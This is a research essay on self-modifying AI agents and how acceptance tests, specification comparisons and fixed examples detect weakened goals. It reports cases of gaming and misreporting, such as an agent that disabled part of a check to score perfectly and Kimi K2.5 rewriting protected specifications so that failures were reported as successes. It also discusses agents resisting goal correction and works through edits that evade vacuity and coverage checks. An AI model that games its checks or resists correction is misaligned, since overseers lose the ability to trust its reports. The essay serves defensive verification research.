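They also assume that the agent's observations don't depend on which modifications it has made. The assumption fails if people inspect the agent's goal and respond to it. For example, suppose operators shut down any agent that values prompt acknowledgements but leave others running. An agent with that goal might then get more prompt acknowledgements by changing its goal, because it would keep running.

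A more basic objection is that the original goal may be wrong. If so, the designers will want to correct it, but a realistic agent will resist the correction, just as it would resist a weakened goal, because either change makes things worse by its present utility function. In Vero, Ye and colleagues could repair the contradictory Base64 specifications, but an agent that judged repairs by its existing goal might refuse them.

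Everitt and colleagues give two related examples. An agent whose designers want it to learn its goal gradually may prefer to stop learning to keep its present goal. An agent that sometimes tries random actions to learn about the world may remove that habit, because random actions lower its expected utility.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but changes the evidence the function receives. The chess agent might alter the chess program to report a win after every game. Likewise, a device could keep its requirement for acknowledgements but rewire the sensor to always report one. Everitt and Hutter address this problem in a separate paper.

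In these terms, the Gödel machine is a realistic agent that makes only changes it can prove beneficial. Its initial policy can be suboptimal, but its axioms must describe its environment correctly. Neither approach lets the agent discover that its original goal was too weak.

### Accepting changes by test score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known system that tests its changes instead of proving them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a new tool's effect on a coding agent is very hard to prove in advance, even when the tool seems certain to help, because the effect depends on how the underlying language model responds to the tool.

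Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

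A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no better than its parent. Its score affects how often the system picks it for further modification. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The Gödel machine could also accept a temporary setback, but only with a proof that it would lead to a better result later.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its goal directly, because the benchmark, the archive and the method of choosing parents are all outside the code it may edit. But a fixed goal did not prevent cheating. In a separate run that rewarded agents for not making up the results of tools they had never used, one agent got a perfect score by disabling part of the check. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers noticed because the archive keeps a traceable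 record of every change.

Later systems have made more of the process editable. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications. They kept the evaluation fixed and, in their main experiments, also fixed how parents are chosen. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change both.

Test scores are noisy, so an agent that makes many changes will sooner or later adopt a bad one by luck. If each of 100 bad changes has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address this by limiting the risk of error over the whole series of changes instead of for each change separately. With high probability, utility then never falls from one accepted version to the next, although the agent may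 find no improvements. This guarantee assumes a fixed utility function, so it does not apply to an agent that can weaken its goal.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows part of the goal to change. In one experiment, the system improves a coding agent alongside a reviewer that grades its work. The reviewer stays fixed for a period, and then a challenger can replace it by scoring higher on code changes that people had already accepted or rejected. If the reviewer is replaced, the system discards all scores that depended on the old one. The resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of the test tasks, compared with 75.0% when the search used a fixed evaluator.

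The Gödel machine uses its current goal to decide whether to adopt a new one, so an early error can persist. Here, every new reviewer has to do well on the same fixed examples. Accuracy on those examples can fall only through measurement error. If each measured score is within η of the true one, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the reviewer it replaces.

However, the fixed examples protect only what they cover. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues evolved reviewers of scientific papers and checked them against real acceptance decisions, but the reviewers were still too lenient towards papers written by AI. To correct this bias, the researchers also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

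## A worked test: which edits by a self-modifier would each method notice?

A self-modifier that proposes a new program may also propose a new specification. One small device is enough to test the earlier methods on such proposals. The device is hypothetical, but the verdicts follow from the definitions already given.

### A controller with two states

The controller has one input, req (a request), and two outputs, ack (an acknowledgement) and log (a record that the controller answered). It has two states.

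| State | ack | log | When the controller enters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | off | off | at the start, and after a step without a request |
| answering | on | on | after a step with a request |

Its specification consists of a timing requirement and a log requirement:

G(req ↔ X ack)

G(ack ↔ log)

The double arrow means "if and only if". An acknowledgement must come one step after each request and at no other time, and the log wire must be on exactly when the acknowledge wire is. If requests arrive at steps 3 and 7, both outputs are on at steps 4 and 8 and off at all other steps.

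Neither vacuity checking nor coverage finds a problem with this specification. Replacing any single occurrence of a variable with "true" or "false" makes the specification fail, so there is no vacuity warning. Two outputs and two states give four possible flips, and each makes ack and log disagree, so coverage is 4 of 4.

Suppose the self-modifier faces only the new-specification test, which requires a proof that the proposed controller meets the proposed specification. Every edit in this table passes that test.

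| Edit | Vacuity check | Flips that break the proof | Does the new version imply the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the specification with "true" | no warning | 0 of 4 | no |
| Apply it only in test mode, which never occurs | warning | 0 of 4 | no |
| Delete the log requirement | no warning | 2 of 4 | no |
| Delete the log requirement and the log output | no warning | 2 of 2 | no |
| Allow ten steps for an acknowledgement | warning | 4 of 4 | no |
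| Allow ten steps, and install a controller that uses every delay | no warning | all | no |
| Define "ack" as the log wire | no warning | 2 of 4 or 4 of 4 | no, if the comparison expands definitions |

Coverage catches the crudest edits, which replace the requirement with "true" or limit it to a test mode the controller never enters, because no flip can break the edited requirement. The vacuity check also catches the test-mode edit, but it passes "true" because of the quirk in its definition described earlier.

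Deleting the log requirement leaves two surviving flips, both of the log wire, so an engineer who reads the coverage report can see that nothing constrains the log any more. But the self-modifier can restore the score by removing the log wire too. The only flips left are then the two of ack, and both break the timing requirement, so coverage is 2 of 2. A report would show this as 100%, the same as before the edit.

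To allow ten steps, the self-modifier replaces the timing requirement with a list of alternatives:

G(req → (X ack ∨ XX ack ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰ ack))

X¹⁰ means ten X's in a row. The arrow now points only one way, because a late acknowledgement may follow a step without a request. If the controller still answers at the next step, nine of the ten alternatives are unnecessary. Replacing any of those nine with "false" leaves the specification true, so the check gives nine warnings.

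These warnings depend on how the check works and how the formula is written. A check that replaces every occurrence of ack at once gives no warning, because ack as a whole still affects the result. The warnings also disappear in logics that can express "within ten steps" with a single operator, because ack then occurs only once in the requirement.

Even with the list of alternatives, the self-modifier can remove the warnings by slowing the controller down. Suppose the new controller starts a timer when a request arrives and acknowledges between one and ten steps later, depending on how busy it is. One acknowledgement answers all the requests that arrived in the meantime. A lone request can now get its only acknowledgement after exactly one step, exactly two, or any other delay up to ten, so removing any alternative from the list would make the property fail. Coverage is complete throughout,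 because flipping one output in any state makes ack and log disagree, whatever the timing.

The last edit does not change the text of the specification. Verification files often define each name by linking it to a wire, and the self-modifier links "ack" to the log wire. When "ack" is replaced by its definition, the requirements become G(req ↔ X log) and G(log ↔ log), so the real acknowledge wire can stay off forever. A tautology check would catch this, but only if it expands definitions and tests each requirement separately. Coverage is 2 of 4 if the coverage tool flips the physical wires, and 4 of 4 if it flips whatever the names refer to.

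### Why better versions of these checks would not help

Vacuity checking and coverage both compare the current specification with the current system, without using the previous specification. An engineer who set out to build a controller without a log, and required only G(req ↔ X ack), would produce the same controller and specification that the self-modifier produced by deleting the log. A check that uses only the current pair must therefore give the same result in both cases, and a warning about the engineer's design would be a false alarm.

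As with the buffer_full exception, such checks no longer reveal a weakening once the system uses the freedom it gained. In the extreme case, the self-modifier proposes a specification D that describes exactly what its new program does. If D fixes every output at every step, any flip in a reachable state violates D, so coverage is complete however bad the program is.

Checking the new specification for inherent vacuity, which doesn't require a system, can also miss a weakening, because the weakened specification may have no redundant parts. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends this check to requirements with time limits, but the same limitation applies.

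Tests can contain errors that go unnoticed in the same way. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark whose expected answers came from a reference program. Grading that program compared its output with its own answers, so it scored perfectly even where it was wrong. One expected answer included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Evidence of the error came from outside this comparison, when three models produced identical figures that contradicted the reference.

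### Proving that the new specification implies the old one

To detect an absorbed weakening, the acceptance test can require the second proof suggested earlier, that the proposed specification S′ implies the original S. This proof and the proof that the new program satisfies S′ together guarantee that the program also satisfies S. The proof about the program is still needed because "false" implies every specification, but no working device can satisfy it.

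For temporal logic, a tool can check the implication by searching for a behaviour that satisfies S′ and violates S. If there is none, the implication holds. If the tool finds one, that behaviour is an example of what the edit newly permits. For the deleted log requirement, this could be a request at step 3, an acknowledgement at step 4 and no log entry. A reviewer can judge that example without reading any formulas.

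This search doesn't use the controller, so slowing the controller down or removing its outputs doesn't affect the result. If the self-modifier proposes the exact description D, the check is equivalent to the old-specification test, because D implies S exactly when every behaviour of the new program satisfies S.

The amount of computation needed depends on the logic. For the linear-time formulas used here, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Known algorithms can take time exponential in the length of the formulas, but the controller's two requirements are short enough that this isn't an obstacle, and the size of the system doesn't matter. The problem is harder still in the worst case for the branching-time logic CTL.

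Contracts in Dafny or Lean can combine quantifiers with integer multiplication, and no algorithm can decide every implication between such statements. A cautious acceptance test must reject every edit the prover cannot settle, including some harmless rewrites.

Restricting the permitted edits can make versions of a requirement easy to compare, with almost no computation. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements with time limits, such as that an elevator must arrive within 30 seconds of a call. It proves that raising the upper limit on "until" or "eventually" always gives a weaker requirement. If two versions differ only in that limit, a tool can compare them by checking which limit is larger.

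Without a proof, it is easy to misjudge whether an edit weakens or strengthens a requirement. Chu and colleagues did not let their drone software change the time limits on "until", because they reasoned that a longer interval makes "a until b" easier to satisfy in one way, since b may come later, but harder in another, since a has to hold for longer. Andrew and colleagues proved that raising the upper limit does not make the requirement harder to satisfy, because any behaviour that satisfied it under the old limit still does under the new one.

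### Signals, definitions and inputs

Removing an output complicates the comparison, because the original specification mentions log and the new controller has no such signal. If the tool lets log take any value, it finds a behaviour with ack on and log off, which violates the original, and it flags the edit. If the tool checks only whether some choice of values for log would satisfy the original, the edit passes, because log can always copy ack. The edit would also pass if the tool dropped every requirement that mentions a missing signal.

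Replacing a signal raises a similar problem. If a new controller sends a message to a database instead of turning on a log wire, somebody has to specify which message corresponds to the old signal. A self-modifier that writes this translation can repeat the trick of defining "ack" as the log wire. The comparison is reliable only if each version of the specification is fully expanded using its own definitions and someone other than the self-modifier controls the translation between them.

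For contracts, the comparison has to include the precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Type-checking* with a task that asks for any integer y greater than a given integer x. They wrote several contracts by hand and tested them on three inputs, with six right outputs and six wrong ones.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
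|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Any program satisfies the contract with the precondition "false", yet a tool that checked only postconditions would give that contract a perfect score. The example shows that this failure is possible, but it doesn't show that models often produce it.

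Comparing specifications also misses a change to the system that stops requests from arising. For example, the self-modifier could install a filter that blocks every request before it reaches the `req` wire. The controller would then stay idle forever and satisfy both requirements.

Whether a vacuity check catches the filter again depends on how the requirement is written. In G(req ↔ X ack), ack still matters because it has to stay off, so the check gives no warning. If the engineer writes the same requirement as two one-way conditions, G(req → X ack) and G(X ack → req), the check finds that ack plays no role in the first and gives a warning.

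### Weakenings that people want

Some edits that fail the comparison are sensible. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) considers a radiation therapy machine with an electron mode and an X-ray mode. In X-ray mode, a spreader must be in place to reduce the strength of the beam:

G(XrayMode → SpreaderIn)

Under some conditions, the only way to guarantee this requirement may be to disable mode switching. A weaker version of the requirement adds a condition to the left of the arrow or an alternative to the right. The form of an edit does not show whether it is safe, because the harmful edits to the request formula also added a condition on the left (test_mode) or an alternative on the right (buffer_full).

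Andrew and colleagues automate one kind of legitimate weakening. If an elevator's main motor fails and a weaker backup takes over, the elevator may no longer arrive within 30 seconds, but it might still arrive within 60. Their algorithm uses a model checker to find a behaviour that breaks the limit, raises the limit just enough to allow it, and repeats this until there are no more violations. This produces the tightest limit that the slower elevator meets, unless the algorithm establishes that no limit would be enough.

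This is useful to its intended users, engineers who want to know how much harm a fault would do. It would be a very bad acceptance test for a self-modifier, because it would approve any slowdown that still had some limit. Trying stricter operators, as Purandare and Somenzi suggest, would not expose such a slowdown, because any tighter limit would fail.

Comparing the old and new versions correctly flags all these edits as weakenings. Somebody then has to decide whether to allow them. One way is to set an allowance for each requirement in advance, as Chu and colleagues do for their drones. For example, a drone that must stay above 5 metres might have an allowance of 2 metres, so the software may set the limit as low as 3 metres. An acceptance test could then require a proof that the new version implies the weakest permitted version, rather than the original.

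*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) treats weakening as temporary and strengthens the requirement again as far as conditions allow. If the system recovers completely, the original requirement applies again and the comparison passes.

### Twenty loosenings of 10%

If each new specification has to imply the one before it, small steps can't add up to a weakening. When S₂ implies S₁ and S₁ implies S₀, S₂ also implies S₀, and the same holds for a chain of any length. Comparing each version only with its predecessor is therefore safe.

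That protection disappears as soon as the rule tolerates small weakenings. Suppose each change may raise a time limit by up to 10%. After n such changes, the limit has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. For an elevator that starts with a limit of 30 seconds:

| Changes | Limit | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 seconds | 1.1 |
| 5 | 48 seconds | 1.6 |
| 10 | 78 seconds | 2.6 |
| 20 | 202 seconds | 6.7 |

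Every change satisfies the rule, but after twenty of them people may wait more than three minutes. If the rule measures the 10% from the original limit instead, it rejects the second change, because 36.3 seconds is more than 33. The allowances in Chu and colleagues' drones work this way, since they define each permitted version by its distance from the original formula.

Comparing with the original does not prevent drift if people keep replacing the original. A team that approves the current limit as its new baseline every month resets the measured change to zero each time. Changing the baseline therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as any single edit, and reviewers should preferably be able to see the first version.

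### How well reference specifications work

Comparing a new version with the original assumes that the original was right. Benchmarks that compare a model's specification with a human-written reference make a similar assumption. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports what happened when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one specification for each task and tried to prove it equivalent.

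| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Fault in the reference | 66 |
| Both were defensible readings of the task | 22 |
| Fault in the model's specification | 9 |
| Faults in both | 1 |
| No result in time | 4 |

Of the 98 mismatches that the model diagnosed, only 10 involved a fault in its own specification. A model's diagnosis of its own work would normally be a reason for doubt, but the audit's human team inspected these diagnoses. CLEVER's team also reviewed and accepted every fault that the full audit reported in CLEVER's references. In this benchmark, then, a mismatch was poor evidence that the new specification was wrong.

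Many faults in the references were small slips in Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task. Nair and colleagues discuss one from a task about the area of a triangle. A misplaced condition makes the reference constrain the result only when the base is 0, so it accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

Trying to prove a program correct is a particularly unreliable way to find a reference specification that is too weak. The audit identified 17 tasks whose faults had weakened the specification, and Claude proved a program correct against the faulty version in 13 of them, compared with only 21 of the other 64 faulty tasks. The exact split is uncertain because the audit used each fault's type to infer whether it had weakened the specification.

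Whether an equivalence proof is practical depends heavily on the prover. Nair and colleagues used an automatic search that tries to prove the implication in both directions. Across four methods of generating specifications, it succeeded for at most 2.1% of them. In one case, the model's specification required a sorted list with no repeats and the same values as the input, while the reference specification required a sorted rearrangement of the input without its duplicates. The two are equivalent, but the search could not prove it. By contrast, Claude, working as an agent with up to an hour for each proof, eventually matched 65 of the 80 CLEVER references that the audit considered sound.

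Random testing is much faster. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) used it on the reference specifications in Verina, the other main Lean benchmark of this kind, and found 13 defects in 9 minutes. Checking equivalence with an AI prover took about 8 hours and helped bring the total to 16. The same tests flagged 18 of CLEVER's tasks, while the later audit found faults in 81. Testing is a good first filter, but a clean result does not show that a reference specification is correct.

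### Fixed examples

A fixed list of examples can take the place of a reference specification, but only examples of forbidden behaviour can expose a weakening.

*Verus-SpecGym* tests specifications for 581 programming-contest problems against valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs.

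| Model | Passed with correct examples only | Passed with all examples |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

For nearly a fifth of the problems, gpt5.3-codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it should not. In one problem, the task is to choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The model defined a function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, although the sticks could form a 1 by 1 square, with a ratio of 16.

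The examples also caught errors that gpt5.3-codex missed when it judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one example. A few dozen examples of each kind would have exposed most of the faulty specifications.

The source of the wrong outputs seems to matter more. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) automatically generated ten wrong outputs for each of 164 tasks by making small changes to correct programs. Across six models, 107 specifications passed the tests with right outputs, and all 107 also passed the tests with wrong outputs.

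Yang and colleagues conclude that, on such simple tasks, a specification that accepts all the right outputs is usually precise enough. They may be right, but the test was also lenient, because a specification failed only if a language model could prove that it accepted a wrong output. The results don't contradict those from Verus-SpecGym, because the tasks differ. Still, people trying to break a program probably find more revealing errors than random changes do.

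The overall scores in this study are hard to interpret too. The best model's specifications passed for only 28% of the tasks. But even with human-written specifications, the best prover could show for only 30% of the tasks that the specification accepted all the right outputs. Much of the failure must therefore lie in the proofs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) scores models on 400 problems in four programming languages. A model succeeds only if its specification covers the stated requirements and the verifier accepts its program. This addresses the weakness of the new-specification test, provided that someone other than the model sets the requirements.

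For the controller, three forbidden behaviours are enough to catch every edit in the main table. Each begins with a single request at step 3 and takes place outside test mode:

- The acknowledge wire turns on at step 4, but the log wire stays off.
- Both wires turn on only at step 5.
- The log wire turns on at step 4, but the acknowledge wire stays off.

The original specification rejects all three, and each edited version accepts at least one. But a self-modifier that knows the list can avoid it. It could permit an acknowledgement after one step or three steps, but not two:

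G(req → (X ack ∨ XXX ack))

Together with the log requirement, this rejects all three examples even though it is weaker than the original. A proof that it implies the original would still fail. Hiding some of the examples makes such an edit harder to design, and Verus-SpecGym hides most of its tests for a similar reason.

### When the self-modifier can edit the checks

These methods all work only if the self-modifier does not control the original specification, its definitions, the allowances, the examples or the program that compares them. If the self-modifier can overwrite the stored original with its own S′, the comparison only checks whether S′ implies itself.

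Some agents already make edits of this kind. In early runs of the *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* audit, the model Kimi K2.5 often changed parts of a file that it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, or rewrote a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers then added a program that compares the protected text with the original, restores it if it has changed, and lets the model continue.

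That repair works because the model cannot change the program that does the restoring. Freezing a specification relies on the same separation. A self-modifier that can rewrite everything needs a different protection, such as Schmidhuber's rule that it may replace its goal only if the change is justified under the current goal.

The same idea can apply to the acceptance test. A self-modifier could replace its current test C with a new test C′ only with a proof that C would accept every change that C′ accepts. As with specifications, this protection carries over from one version to the next, so a long series of replacements cannot gradually loosen the test.

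This is easier than proving that C′ is reliable in an absolute sense. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. But it may well be able to prove that a faster checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept.

The rule requires every new test to be at least as strict as the old one, so the self-modifier can never correct a test that rejects too much. The proof assumes that the hardware will run C′ as written. A gap in the first test can also persist through every replacement. For example, if C compares the text of two specifications but not the definitions of their terms, C′ may do the same, and a controller that defines "ack" as the log wire will pass both.
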